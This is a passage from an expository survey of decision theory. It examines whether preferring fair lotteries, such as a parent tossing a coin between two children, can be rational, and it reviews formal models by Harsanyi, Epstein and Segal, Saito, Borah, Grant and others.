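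| Ticket | Option with P's probabilities | Option with Q's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | $0 | $0 |
| 21–30 | $50 | $0 |
| 31–50 | $50 | $50 |
| 51–70 | $100 | $50 |
| 71–100 | $100 | $100 |

The option with P's probabilities is at least as good on every ticket and better on tickets 21–30 and 51–70, which match the two shifts of probability in the earlier proof. Whenever P dominates Q and the agent can rank the outcomes, lining up the results this way gives a pair of options like these.

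The rest of the argument generalizes Russell's scooter example and needs three premises:

- Weak statewise dominance: an option that is certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good.
- Stochasticism, his name for indifference between equally distributed options: two options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good.
- Transitivity.

By Stochasticism, any option with P's probabilities is as good as the ticket option with those probabilities, and the same holds for Q. By weak statewise dominance, P's ticket option is at least as good as Q's. Transitivity then implies that any option with P's probabilities is at least as good as any option with Q's. To get the strict rule, Russell adds that one option is strictly better than another if it is certain to turn out at least as well and the reverse is not certain.

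The parent accepts Stochasticism, because her formula V depends only on the children's chances. She also satisfies transitivity, because V assigns every lottery a number. So she must reject statewise dominance. If she slightly prefers that Abigail win, she chooses the ten-ticket draw over an outright gift to Abigail, even though the gift gives a better result on Benjamin's four tickets and the same result on the other six.

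The parent can't keep her preference for the toss by rejecting Stochasticism instead. A parent who prefers a fair coin to one loaded in an unknown direction does reject Stochasticism. But if she ranks the two children's wins equally, weak statewise dominance alone rules out her preference for the toss, as it does in Diamond's example.

Russell defends statewise dominance by arguing that evaluating an option means weighing up the ways it might turn out. If A is sure to turn out at least as well as B, every point in favour of B is matched by a point at least as strong in favour of A, so A is no worse however one trades off good and bad results. The parent replies that this leaves out her reason for tossing the coin. Benjamin's having had a chance is a merit of the whole arrangement, and she will not find it by looking at the heads and tails results separately.

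Russell also counts everything that affects how good a result is as part of the outcome, so he could reply, as Fleurbaey does, that the results don't tie if Benjamin's chance matters. Unless the parent redescribes the outcomes, they must hold that one option can be better than another without turning out better in any state, which is hard to accept.

### Whether society is an exception

Someone might accept all this for an individual's own gambles and deny that it applies to an official who distributes goods. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from the expected-utility axioms and respect for unanimity, shows what is at stake. As Epstein and Segal state it, unanimity need only cover indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. With individual utilities U₁, …, Uₙ, society's utility is then

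W(P) = w₁U₁(P) + … + wₙUₙ(P) + constant.

If society must also prefer a lottery whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, all the weights can be positive.

The reason for the weighted sum is easy to see. Society is indifferent whenever everyone else is, so its utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Let f be the function that turns such a list into society's utility. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each person's expected utility, and because society maximizes expected utility too, it also averages society's. In Diamond's case this means

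f(½, ½) = ½f(1, 0) + ½f(0, 1).

So the coin cannot be better than both outright gifts. The same holds for every mixture of every pair of lotteries, so f cannot curve and must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

Mongin and Pivato note that Sen and others dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, for reasons to do with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The official's problem doesn't depend on that dispute, because a weighted sum of any such utilities includes nothing extra for sharing chances.

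Diamond objected that applying independence to society makes only the final allocation matter, not how society chose it. Epstein and Segal cite a real case in which many people share his reaction. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been drawn by lot, since nothing else puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. The judge also said that lots guard against partiality, which is the reason Peitler accepts.

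Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces the criticism from Diamond through Sen to Harsanyi's 1975 response. Harsanyi saw no reason to exempt social decisions from a principle that binds individual ones. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, then argued that policy decisions cannot escape the axioms of rational choice. His argument is that rationality requires independence, that those who decide for others must be at least as rational as those who decide for themselves, and that society's ranking must therefore satisfy independence and hence dominance.

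The demand that officials be rational is hard to refuse, so Diamond's side does better to attack the premise that rationality requires independence. Machina's example of the parent gives them a reason to doubt that it does for individuals. *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Borah 2019) gives a more striking example. Tom and Bob both need a kidney, and there is only one. Tom would rather get it himself, but he prefers a lottery that gives Bob a 10% chance of it to getting it for certain. As Borah points out, this preference violates dominance, which all standard models of choice under risk satisfy. If Tom is being generous rather than irrational, independence is doubtful for individuals as well as for officials. Anyone who thinks Tom is confused has to think the official is confused too.

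Harsanyi also argued that deliberate lotteries are superfluous, because accidents of birth and personal history have already distributed people's chances. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than nature's. In one of his examples, a government could use genetic engineering to reassign people's genes at random, but few would want it to. Epstein and Segal answer that a preference for lotteries applies only when society is indifferent between the results. If nature has already tossed a fair coin and society takes that toss into account, the claims may no longer be equal, and another toss may make things worse. This answer requires society to keep track of risks people have already run. It also works better for a case like the kidney, where nothing in the patients' histories has settled who should get it, than for the distribution of talents, where people can disagree about whether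 nature's draw was fair.

### What follows from granting Diamond's point

Bradley and Stefánsson ask what else one must believe if Diamond is right. They give up statewise dominance for society but keep *ex ante* Pareto, which says that when everyone's rankings of their own prospects agree, society must rank the options the same way.

Suppose an official can either give $100 to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Which is better depends on two amounts. The first, c, is the sure sum that Ann and Bob each find exactly as good as a half chance of $100. The second, e, is the sum for which the official finds giving e to each of them exactly as good as giving $100 to Ann alone. If Ann and Bob are neutral about risk, c is $50. If the official dislikes unequal amounts, e might be $40. The toss is then as good as giving each of them $50, while the gift to Ann is only as good as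 giving each of them $40, so the official should toss.

The outright gift is better if these attitudes are reversed, so that Ann and Bob dislike risk (c is $40) and the official doesn't mind inequality (e is $50). The toss is better exactly when e is below c, that is, when the official is more averse to inequality than the recipients are to risk. She respects statewise dominance only if e equals c. The two are always equal for a utilitarian who adds up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, because the equation that defines e, 2u(e) = u($100) + u($0), is twice the equation that defines c. If Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk, the toss is better when e is below both people's values of c and worse when it is above both. When e is between them, the answer depends on how the official combines their interests.

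This is a problem for explaining the toss with rank-dependent utility. The official cannot use the theory to rank social options, since it implies statewise dominance. She could instead let Ann and Bob use it to rank their own prospects. But with r(p) = p², a half chance of a kidney is worth a quarter as much to each patient as a certain one, so tossing the coin halves the total value. She would need a strong aversion to inequality to outweigh that loss. Bradley and Stefánsson also consider functions r that overweight small chances and underweight large ones, as many people seem to. An official who simply added up the patients' values might then hold a lottery among three patients but give something up to avoid one between two, which doesn't match how people think about fairness.

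Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory on which chances are themselves goods, with decreasing marginal value. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient and the kidney is worth 1, the toss yields a total of 1.2 and also distributes the value more equally. An official can favour the toss without any special aversion to inequality, as long as she does not prefer inequality. Bradley and Stefánsson find independent support in people's dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities, which the decreasing marginal value of chances can explain.

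That support is indirect, because a dislike of unknown probabilities shows what people choose, not what is good for them. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge the difference and hold that having a chance is good for a person whether or not she prefers it. Their defence of the coin relies heavily on this claim, which will be rejected by anyone who thinks that Benjamin's chance did him no good because it came to nothing. The theory also favours loaded coins in some cases. If the marginal value of chances falls faster for either Ann or Bob, an official who wants the largest total will give them unequal odds, even though they would benefit equally from the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, but add that officials rarely know enough about people to depart from equal odds.

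### Outcomes that the agent cannot compare

The argument from states requires that a dominating lottery's outcomes can be matched with those of the lottery it dominates so that they are at least as good in every state. Under the usual definition of dominance, this can fail when some outcomes are incomparable. Inga's unreliable coffee shop meets that definition, but no matching makes it at least as good in every state, because it is closed a third of the time and the other shop always gives her something. Russell therefore builds the matching into the definition. On this definition, P dominates Q if some joint distribution over pairs of outcomes has P as its first marginal and Q as its second, and puts all its probability on pairs whose first member is at least as good as the second.

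For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, this definition agrees with the test that uses sets of outcomes. The stepwise proof from independence also works, since each pair in the joint distribution specifies which probability to move and where. With infinitely many outcomes, the test with sets can give the wrong result. Russell's Lexy cares about love and money, and any extra love matters more to her than any amount of money. The amount of love she gets is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and she can also pick up a $100 bill. Leaving the bill on the ground passes the test with sets, because both choices give the same chance of reaching every threshold. Yet if she leaves it, she has $100 less and no more love. Under Russell's definition, leaving the bill does not dominate taking it.

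An official who finds Ann's win and Bob's win incomparable can toss her coin without violating dominance, but she still violates independence. If the toss is strictly better than the gift to Ann, independence implies that Bob's win is strictly better than Ann's. If the toss is also strictly better than the gift to Bob, independence implies the opposite, which is a contradiction.

But independence has odd consequences of its own when outcomes are incomparable. Lederman describes Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She wouldn't choose to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, though she isn't indifferent about either trade. A coin will now decide which of the trades she makes. Lederman shows that independence requires her to prefer this gamble to keeping what she has:

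1. Mira values each additional marble or matchstick equally and is neutral about risk. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is therefore as good to her as no change, and so is the same gamble with marbles.
2. By independence, a four-way draw among these gains and losses is also as good as no change.
3. Now add four marbles to the result in which she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result in which she loses marbles. The improved draw is better than no change.
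4. In half of the improved draw she gains four matchsticks and loses either no marbles or four, which is as good to her as losing two. In the other half the roles are reversed. So the improved draw is as good as the coin toss between the two trades.

Mira must therefore prefer the toss to her present collection, although she doesn't prefer either of the toss's possible results to that collection. Dominance doesn't require this preference, because it leaves the toss and the collection unranked. Lederman calls the principle that forbids such preferences Negative Dominance, and concludes that people with incomplete preferences must give up either it or independence. The parent's critics often rely on both principles. They say that the parent's preference violates independence and that nothing in the possible results explains it. But Mira is open to the second objection because she obeys independence.

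### Infinitely many outcomes

Even the expected-utility axioms don't always guarantee that preferences respect strict dominance. The statistician Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts, which are functions from states to consequences. He treated every set of states as an event with a probability. Stinchcombe (1997) explains in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* that this makes Savage's probabilities only finitely additive, which means the probability of a union of infinitely many mutually exclusive events can exceed the sum of their probabilities.

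For example, let the states be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, all equally likely. Even numbers have probability ½ and multiples of seven have probability 1/7, but each single number has probability 0. Stinchcombe reports two acts from Peter Wakker's 1993 work. One pays 1/n in state n and the other pays 1/(n + 1), so the first pays more in every state. Yet for any positive amount, both acts pay more than that amount in only finitely many states, which have a total probability of 0. If utility is continuous, both acts therefore have the same expected utility as getting nothing, and the agent is indifferent between them.

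The same problem arises with other probability distributions. Savage's axioms imply that an agent can divide any event of positive probability into parts of any proportion. A single state can't be divided, so it must have probability 0. Whenever the states can be numbered, an act that pays 1/n in state n therefore has the same expected utility as an act that pays nothing. For larger sets of states, similar examples follow from a further axiom of set theory.

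Whether the agent violates dominance depends on how dominance is formulated. Compare the act that pays 1/n with a sure payment of nothing. Both give the same probability of *at least* x for every amount x, so a definition based on those probabilities doesn't distinguish them. But the act has probability 1 of paying *more than* nothing, compared with 0 for the sure payment. The agent also violates strict statewise dominance if it is applied to events, since the act is better throughout an event of probability 1.

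Stinchcombe describes the advantage as very small, because it is below any positive amount with probability 1. He removes the paradox by embedding the states in a larger set on which probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events equals the sum of their probabilities. On the larger set the two acts are equal with probability 1, but some sets of states no longer have a probability.

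These examples don't justify the parent's preference. Savage's agent is indifferent to an improvement, while the parent strictly prefers the option without it. The examples also need infinitely many consequences, and a coin toss between two children has only two. If two acts have finitely many consequences, and one is better throughout an event of positive probability, then some particular improvement in utility has positive probability, so expected utility must rise.

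## Mathematical models of preferences that value equal chances

The parent's preference for a coin toss violates several axioms, but it is systematic, because her formula V ranks every lottery. Economists have found axioms that imply formulas like hers, and their theorems show which principles she can keep and which she must give up.

### What a representation theorem proves

A function represents an agent's preferences if it assigns P at least as high a number as Q exactly when the agent considers P at least as good as Q. A representation theorem states that preferences satisfy a list of axioms if and only if some function of a particular form represents them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does this for expected utility. Most such theorems also establish how much a function of that form can vary and still represent the same preferences. In expected utility, for example, the zero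 point and unit of u are arbitrary.

Preferences that a numerical function can represent must be complete and transitive, because the ranking of numbers is. But any such function represents some preferences. For example, −(p − 0.37)², where p is Ann's chance of winning, represents the preferences of an official who wants that chance to be as close as possible to 37%, for no reason. The official's preferences are complete and transitive, but the formula does not justify them.

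Whether an agent respects dominance also doesn't depend on whether a real-valued function can represent her preferences. The parent's preferences can be represented this way, yet they violate dominance. *Event Exchangeability* (Chew and Sagi, 2005) describes the opposite case, someone who ranks money lotteries by their average payout and breaks ties in favour of the smaller variance. She respects dominance because a strictly dominating lottery has a higher average. But no real-valued function represents her preferences, because each of the uncountably many averages would need its own interval of numbers in which to rank the variances, and the number line has room for only countably many separate intervals.

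A theorem is still useful in an argument about rationality, because anyone who rejects a consequence of the formula has to reject at least one of the axioms.

### No lottery better than its best outcome

The parent violates a principle much weaker than independence. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni (2009), in *Fairness*, call it Property U: an agent never prefers a lottery to getting the lottery's best outcome for certain. If the possible outcomes are x₁, …, xₙ, then

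V(lottery) ≤ the largest of u(x₁), …, u(xₙ).

Expected utility never ranks a lottery above its best outcome, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Neither does rank-dependent utility, which starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds at most the full value of each improvement on it. Under betweenness, an axiom of several other theories, a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them, so the principle holds there too. By contrast, the parent's best draw scored 0.36, higher than the 0.20 for giving Abigail the treat outright.

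Dominance implies Property U, because getting the best outcome for certain dominates any lottery over that outcome and worse ones. The reverse is not true. Someone who judges a lottery by its most likely outcome satisfies Property U, since she never ranks a lottery above its best outcome. But she prefers a 60% chance of $50 to a lottery that pays $50 with probability 30% and $100 with probability 30%, because the second lottery's most likely outcome is $0, even though it dominates the first.

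Kircher and colleagues call any theory "utilitarian" if it evaluates lotteries by the utilities of their final outcomes and satisfies Property U. They choose this definition, which is much broader than the usual one, to make a point about where fairness can enter. Changing the numbers a and b to reflect fairness cannot account for the parent's preference, because she prefers the toss to whichever outcome has the larger number.

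A violation of Property U isn't always a sign of fairness, though. Original prospect theory, for example, might give a probability of 10% a decision weight of 0.19. A lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100 would then score 0.19 × 955 = 181.45, far above the 100 of its best prize. The excess arises because the decision weights add up to 1.9, and it disappears in the later version of the theory.

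### One set of probabilities without monotonicity

Savage's method of deriving an agent's probabilities from her ranking of acts relies on a monotonicity axiom, P3, which applies event by event. Suppose two acts differ only on an event to which the agent gives some weight, where one yields x and the other yields y. P3 requires that the first act be at least as good as the second exactly when x is at least as good as y outright. If she is indifferent between x and y, she must also be indifferent between the two acts.

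Machina and David Schmeidler showed in 1992 that an agent can drop Savage's version of independence and still be probabilistically sophisticated. But they kept P3, and their agents respect dominance. Grant replaces P3 with either of two weaker conditions. Both concern cases where the agent would rather have x than y throughout two separate events, E and F, given what happens elsewhere.

- Upper condition: having x on E and y on F is better than having y on both.
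- Lower condition: having x on both is better than having x on E and y on F.

P3 implies both conditions, but an agent in Grant's theory needs to satisfy only one. Suppose the parent ranks the two children's wins equally and k is 1, so V(p) = p(1 − p). Event E has probability 0.3 and F has probability 0.2. Abigail can still win if neither happens, which adds 0.2 to her total chance of winning.

| Winner on E | Winner on F | Abigail's chance p | V(p) |
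|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | Benjamin | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Abigail | Benjamin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Abigail | Abigail | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The parent would rather Abigail win on both events than on neither. She satisfies the upper condition, since 0.25 is more than 0.16, but violates the lower one, since 0.25 is more than 0.21. The upper condition holds for her whatever the probabilities are, because V rises to a single peak and then falls, so any chance between two others scores higher than the worse of them. In general, the upper condition allows a preference for mixing and the lower one allows a dislike of it.

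This explains how the parent can act on one probability distribution and still violate dominance. She first uses her probabilities to turn an act into a lottery, then uses V to rank the lottery. Her beliefs are ordinary, and only her ranking of lotteries conflicts with dominance.

Recovering those beliefs from the parent's choices is harder. The usual method is to ask which event a person would rather bet on, but it fails here because the parent has no favourite prize. If E has probability 0.6, giving Abigail the treat when E happens scores 0.24, and so does giving it to her when E doesn't happen, so comparing the two doesn't reveal which the parent considers more likely. We can instead split E into two parts that the parent treats as interchangeable, meaning that swapping the winners between them never matters to her, whatever happens elsewhere. Each part has probability 0.3, and splitting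 the complement in the same way gives two parts with probability 0.2 each. Letting Abigail win on only one part of E scores 0.21, while letting her win on only one part of the complement scores 0.16. The parent's preference for the former shows that she thinks E is more likely.

Chew and Sagi try to base the theory of subjective probability on interchangeable events, but the parent's preferences are a counterexample. Suppose three events have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She is indifferent to swapping the winners between the two larger events. She is also indifferent to swapping them between one large event and the other two events combined, because V gives p and 1 − p the same score. It looks as if adding the small event to a large one did not make it any more likely. Grant's axioms, unlike Chew and Sagi's, allow for this case.

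They reply that the problem comes from assuming only two outcomes. If the parent can also imagine both children getting chocolate, or neither, she will care whether the chocolate comes with an event of probability 0.6 or with its complement. They prove that their axiom follows from either of Grant's conditions if, for every act, some outcome is good enough to improve it and some outcome is bad enough to make it worse. The reply is reasonable, since real parents can imagine outcomes worse than either child getting the chocolate. It also means that Grant's theorem supports the claim that the parent's beliefs are coherent but gives no reason to accept her values.

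### A quadratic formula for society

Epstein and Segal keep most of Harsanyi's theorem, including his assumption that each individual maximizes expected utility. They give up the independence axiom for society and put in its place mixture symmetry, which Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, had proposed as a weakening of both independence and betweenness. In its simplest form, mixture symmetry requires that if P and Q are equally good, then

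αP + (1 − α)Q is exactly as good as (1 − α)P + αQ.

Under independence, both of these mixtures would also be as good as P and Q. Mixture symmetry requires only that they be as good as each other, so a 70:30 draw and a 30:70 draw can both be better than either option outright. Epstein and Segal also assume that society prefers to randomize between equally good options when individuals disagree about them. Society's utility then has the form

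W(P) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼUᵢ(P)Uⱼ(P) + Σᵢ bᵢUᵢ(P),

where Uᵢ(P) is individual i's expected utility. The function is strictly quasi-concave, which means that a mixture of two equally good but different lists of expected utilities is always better than either.

A short calculation shows why products of utilities fit mixture symmetry. Let t be the probability of P in a mixture of P and Q. Each individual's expected utility changes in a straight line as t changes, so W must have the form A + Bt + Ct². If P and Q are equally good, W is the same at t = 0 and t = 1, which makes C equal to −B. Hence

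W = A + Bt(1 − t).

Replacing t with 1 − t leaves W unchanged, as mixture symmetry requires. When B is positive, W is highest at t = ½, so equal chances are preferred whenever two options tie and individuals disagree about them.

A simple case with two people is W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂, which has the same form as the parent's formula for a treat that might go to neither child. So in Diamond's example a fair coin scores ¼ higher than an outright gift, and society respects unanimity, as the parent does.

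Fairness may not require mixture symmetry. A society could instead rank lotteries by the product of everyone's expected utilities, as in Nash's bargaining solution and a proposal called geometric rationality. This product is quadratic for two people but not for three. Suppose P gives three people expected utilities of 1, 1 and 4, while Q gives them 2, 2 and 1. Both products are 4. A mixture with three parts Q to one part P gives everyone 1.75 and has a product of about 5.36. The reverse mixture has a product of about 5.08, so mixture symmetry fails. The best mixture gives P a probability of 4/9 rather than ½.

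This society respects unanimity and values shared chances, and its preference for 4/9 does not seem unfair. P and Q are not mirror images, so it is hard to see why a fair coin should be the best way to choose between them. Mixture symmetry looks more like a way to select the simplest curved formula than a moral principle.

The quadratic formula also ignores ex post fairness, as does every function of expected utilities alone. W has the same value for a coin flip that decides whether both people get the good or neither does as for one that decides which of them gets it.

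### Why models of inequality aversion miss the coin toss

In Epstein and Segal's model, society evaluates everyone's prospects from outside. Experimental economists more often study people whose own money is at stake. Fudenberg and Levine consider outcomes (m, y), in which I receive m and you receive y, and lotteries in which a fair coin selects one of two outcomes. Suppose two such lotteries give the same outcome on heads. Independence requires that if I consider the first lottery's outcome on tails at least as good as the second's, I also consider the first lottery at least as good as the second.

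They define two kinds of ex ante fairness. I care about *fairness for you* if there is at least one sacrifice that I would not make for you if the outcome were certain, but would make on the tails side of a coin flip when heads is much better for me and worse for you. I care about *fairness for me* if there is at least one opportunity to enrich myself at your expense that I would decline if the outcome were certain, but would take on tails when heads leaves me far behind.

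No preferences satisfy independence and either kind of fairness. This follows immediately because each definition describes two outcomes whose ranking changes when both are paired with the same result on heads, and independence rules out any such change. The theorem therefore shows more about how strict independence is than about fairness.

Fudenberg and Levine examine five models, including Fehr and Schmidt's, that differ in how they define fairness. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, I care about my amount and my share of the total. In Charness and Rabin's, I care about my amount, the smaller of the two amounts and the total. Cox and Sadiraj add up powers of both amounts, with weights that depend on who has more, and Andreoni and Miller add up such powers with fixed weights. All five models assign a number to the final amounts (m, y). If I maximize the expected value of that number when a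 coin is tossed, the result on tails contributes half of its own number whatever happens on heads. A penalty for inequality within an outcome therefore can't make the value of one outcome depend on what would have happened in the other.

One could instead apply a model to the amounts people *expect* to receive. A simple version of Andreoni and Miller's formula is √m + √y.

| Lottery | Average of √m + √y | √m + √y for expected amounts |
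|---|---|---|
| 1 to me for certain, 0 to you | 1 | 1 |
| A coin gives one of us 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A coin gives both of us 1 or neither | 1 | 1.41 |

If the model uses expected amounts, I prefer tossing for a single prize to keeping it. But I am then indifferent between that toss and one in which we both win or both lose, just as Epstein and Segal's society was. With Fehr and Schmidt's formula, using expected amounts also makes me neutral about risk to my own money, which many people are not.

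Fudenberg and Levine's other theorem explains why it is difficult to do better. It shows that transitive preferences cannot combine three properties:

- Ex post fairness: in some case, I prefer a coin that makes us both better off together to one that makes us better off at opposite times.
- Correlation invariance: if your amounts on heads and tails are the same in both lotteries, my ranking of them doesn't change when your two amounts change places.
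- State independence: I am indifferent to swapping the labels "heads" and "tails".

Suppose I prefer heads (0, 0), tails (1, 1) to heads (1, 0), tails (0, 1). In both lotteries you get 0 on heads and 1 on tails. If we swap your two amounts in each lottery, correlation invariance implies that I prefer heads (0, 1), tails (1, 0) to heads (1, 1), tails (0, 0). Relabelling the sides of the coin turns this into a preference for heads (1, 0), tails (0, 1) over heads (0, 0), tails (1, 1), which is the opposite of my original preference.

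Correlation invariance is the natural property to give up. Without it, I have to know what you will receive in each case before I can rank two gambles on my own money. Fudenberg and Levine point out that giving up this property allows a weighted average of expected utility and the utility of expected amounts to satisfy both kinds of fairness.

### Weighing expected amounts against actual ones

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives that weighted average from axioms. He begins with two brothers who love football. One of them finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or offer to toss a coin for it. Tossing the coin equalizes their chances, but the finder will envy his brother if he loses. His preferences satisfy Saito's axioms if and only if they have the form

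V(P) = δU(E[x]) + (1 − δ)E[U(x)], with δ between 0 and 1.

Here x is the allocation, the list of what each person receives, and E[x] is the list of expected amounts. U is Fehr and Schmidt's function, with weight e on being behind (envy) and weight g on being ahead (guilt). The number δ measures how much the finder cares about equal chances compared with equal results. In this example, e = 0.8, g = 0.7, δ = 0.8 and the ticket is worth 1.

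| Option | Expected amounts (finder, brother) | U(E[x]) | E[U(x)] | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder keeps the ticket | 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Coin toss | ½, ½ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Brother gets the ticket | 0, 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.80 |

The toss scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.35, which is higher than the score for keeping the ticket, even though the toss can only lead to keeping the ticket or to the result the finder likes least. This ranking violates Property U and strict dominance.

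A biased coin is less attractive. If the finder's chance of the ticket is λ, and λ is at least ½, then V = 0.4 − 0.1λ, so a 60% chance scores 0.34 and a 90% chance scores 0.31. Because V changes in a straight line between ½ and 1, the best choice is normally at one end. Saito proves that when e is larger than g, the finder shares the chances equally if

δ ≥ (1 + e − g) / (e + g)

and otherwise keeps the ticket, with indifference at the exact boundary. In the example the boundary is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Unlike the parent with her ten tickets, the finder never has a reason to settle on 60:40.

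The condition is hard to meet. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have e = 1 and g = 0.6. These people toss the coin only if δ is at least 0.875, which means giving equal chances at least seven times the weight of equal results. Since δ cannot exceed 1, nobody tosses the coin unless g is at least ½. People with g above ½ are exactly those who would split a dollar evenly when they could keep it all, because an even split is worth ½ to them and keeping the dollar is worth 1 − g. Saito's model with Fehr and Schmidt's function therefore predicts that people who refuse to share divisible money will not share chances either, which an experiment could test.

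Saito's five axioms are as follows.

- Rationality: preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and when everyone receives the same amount, more is better.
- Inequality aversion: the finder would not choose to make one other person better or worse off than everyone else.
- Independence for amounts: averaging two allocations with the same third allocation preserves their ranking, provided that the averaging never combines a case where someone is ahead of the finder with a case where that person is behind him.
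- Independence for probabilities: mixing two lotteries with the same third option preserves their ranking if that option gives everyone the same amount.
- Dominance: a lottery that is at least as good as another both in its expected amounts and in its average result is at least as good overall.

The last axiom shares a name with first-order stochastic dominance but is a different condition. It uses, for each allocation, the amount that would be just as good if everyone received it. For the finder this amount is 0.3 when he has the ticket and −0.8 when his brother has it. A coin toss that gives both brothers a ticket or neither has the same expected amounts as the toss for one ticket, but its average result is 0.5 instead of −0.25, so the axiom ranks it higher. The axiom does not rank the toss for one ticket against keeping the ticket, because the toss is better in expected amounts (0.5 against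 0.3) but worse in its average result (−0.25 against 0.3).

The axioms about sure allocations yield Fehr and Schmidt's function, U. Saito's dominance axiom implies that the value of a lottery depends only on U(E[x]) and E[U(x)], and never falls when they rise. Independence for probabilities makes the trade-off between them the same everywhere, so the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. This gives the formula, in which δ determines the slope of those lines.

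An experimenter can measure δ with a coin flip in which the finder neither gains nor loses and his brother gains or loses 1. The brothers' expected amounts are equal, so only the unequal outcomes count against the flip. If the finder considers it as bad as a sure loss of 0.15 for each brother, then δ = 1 − 2(0.15)/(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.8.

Giving up full independence affects more than the coin toss. Take someone with the same envy and guilt but a δ of only 0.2. He keeps the ticket. He also prefers an outcome of 0.4 for each brother, worth 0.4 to him, to one in which he gets 1 and his brother gets 2, worth 0.2. Now suppose heads gives him 10 and his brother nothing, and tails gives one of these two outcomes. The lottery is worth 1.70 to him with 0.4 each on tails, and 1.75 with 1 and 2. He now prefers the tails outcome that puts his brother ahead, because his brother gets nothing on heads. This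 again violates strict dominance. A similar example works for any δ above 0, unless e and g are both zero.

Saito's formula does not make Machina's parent prefer the toss if she receives nothing herself, because Fehr and Schmidt's function compares the decision maker with each other person but does not compare the others with one another. If her envy weight is e for both children, each outright gift scores −e. The toss gives each child an expected ½, so the two penalties of e/2 give it the same score. Saito shows that other functions can replace Fehr and Schmidt's, such as Charness and Rabin's, which takes into account the smallest amount that anyone receives. With that function, the parent can prefer the toss, provided she has something herself and so is not always the worst off.

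### What the other person might have received

Borah (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences in Environments of Risk*, gives a different explanation of why a selfish person might share a chance. Someone who wins €20 after giving another person a chance of it may feel better about winning than someone who simply kept the money. The other person ends up with nothing in both cases, but in one of them he could have won. Borah calls this a concern for counterfactuals. He writes the value of a lottery P as

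U(P) = Σ P(z)[u(z) + θv(what others face, given z) + (1 − θ)v(what others faced at the start)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes z that the decision maker might receive. The function u reflects her tastes and v her moral values. The weight θ measures how much she cares about other people's actual prospects once her own outcome is settled, and 1 − θ how much she cares about the prospects that they had before.

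The counterfactual term does not by itself violate dominance. If v is an expected utility and does not depend on z, averaging others' prospects over her own outcomes gives their initial prospects. The formula then reduces to the expected value of u plus v, so she maximizes expected utility. Borah's theorems therefore assume that her values can vary with what she gets, and his most general one also allows her to weight other people's probabilities unevenly.

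The uneven weights can explain a small gift of probability. Suppose the €20 is worth 1 to the decision maker, and the other person's getting it is worth 0.8 to her. Let θ be ½, and let her give weights of 0.19 and 0.26 to other people's chances of 10% and 20%, as in the earlier example from prospect theory. If the other person has a 10% chance, the lottery is worth

0.9 + ½(0.1)(0.8) + ½(0.19)(0.8) = 1.016.

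Keeping the money is worth 1 to her, giving it away is worth 0.8, and a lottery that gives the other person a 20% chance is worth 0.984. She therefore gives up a 10% chance but no more, although she would much rather keep the money than give it away. Tom, who wanted Bob to have a 10% chance of the kidney, could have preferences like these.

Borah applies the model to elections decided by one randomly drawn ballot. Each voter prefers a selfish option to a moral one. If she respects dominance, she votes for the selfish option however many others vote, since her ballot matters only if it is drawn. With the numbers above, and everyone else voting selfishly, a voter in the model votes for the moral option in a group of ten and for the selfish one in a group of five. More generally, Borah proves that if voters overweight small chances and underweight large ones in a suitable way, the only symmetric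 equilibrium in which they don't randomize has everyone voting selfishly in small enough groups and morally in large enough ones.

The axioms behind the formula restrict independence to *comparable* lotteries. Two lotteries are comparable if they give the decision maker the same chances of each outcome, and if differences in what others face matter to her for at most one of those outcomes. Mixing such lotteries doesn't change her own prospects, so it cannot change the balance between her tastes and her values. Further axioms require that her choices reveal consistent values and that the weight θ not depend on what she receives.

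Saito objects to a later version of Borah's model because its term for opportunity depends only on the other person's chances. If a coin decides which of us wins, you have a chance of ½. You have the same chance if I am certain to win and the coin decides only whether you win too. The term is the same in both cases, but our chances are equal only in the first. Saito is right if fairness means equality. Borah's approach suits someone who thinks the other person deserves some chance, not necessarily one equal to her own. The parent who saw some value in a coin biased nine to one had this kind of concern, while the parent who called that coin a sham wanted equality.

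Borah also claims that dominance is necessary for separating how desirable an agent finds an outcome from how likely she considers an event. If this means that an observer cannot recover her probabilities without dominance, Grant's theorem shows that the claim is too strong. Her choices can reveal a single set of probabilities even when the desirability of an outcome depends on the lottery that produced it.

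The table compares the models. Epstein and Segal, Saito, and Borah take the probabilities as given and rank lotteries directly, so they assume probabilistic sophistication, while Grant derives it.

| Model | Main axioms | What it gives up | Probabilistic sophistication | Can it break dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Savage's ordering of acts; continuity; a revised likelihood axiom; the upper or lower condition | Independence and P3 | Yes, derived from choices | Yes |
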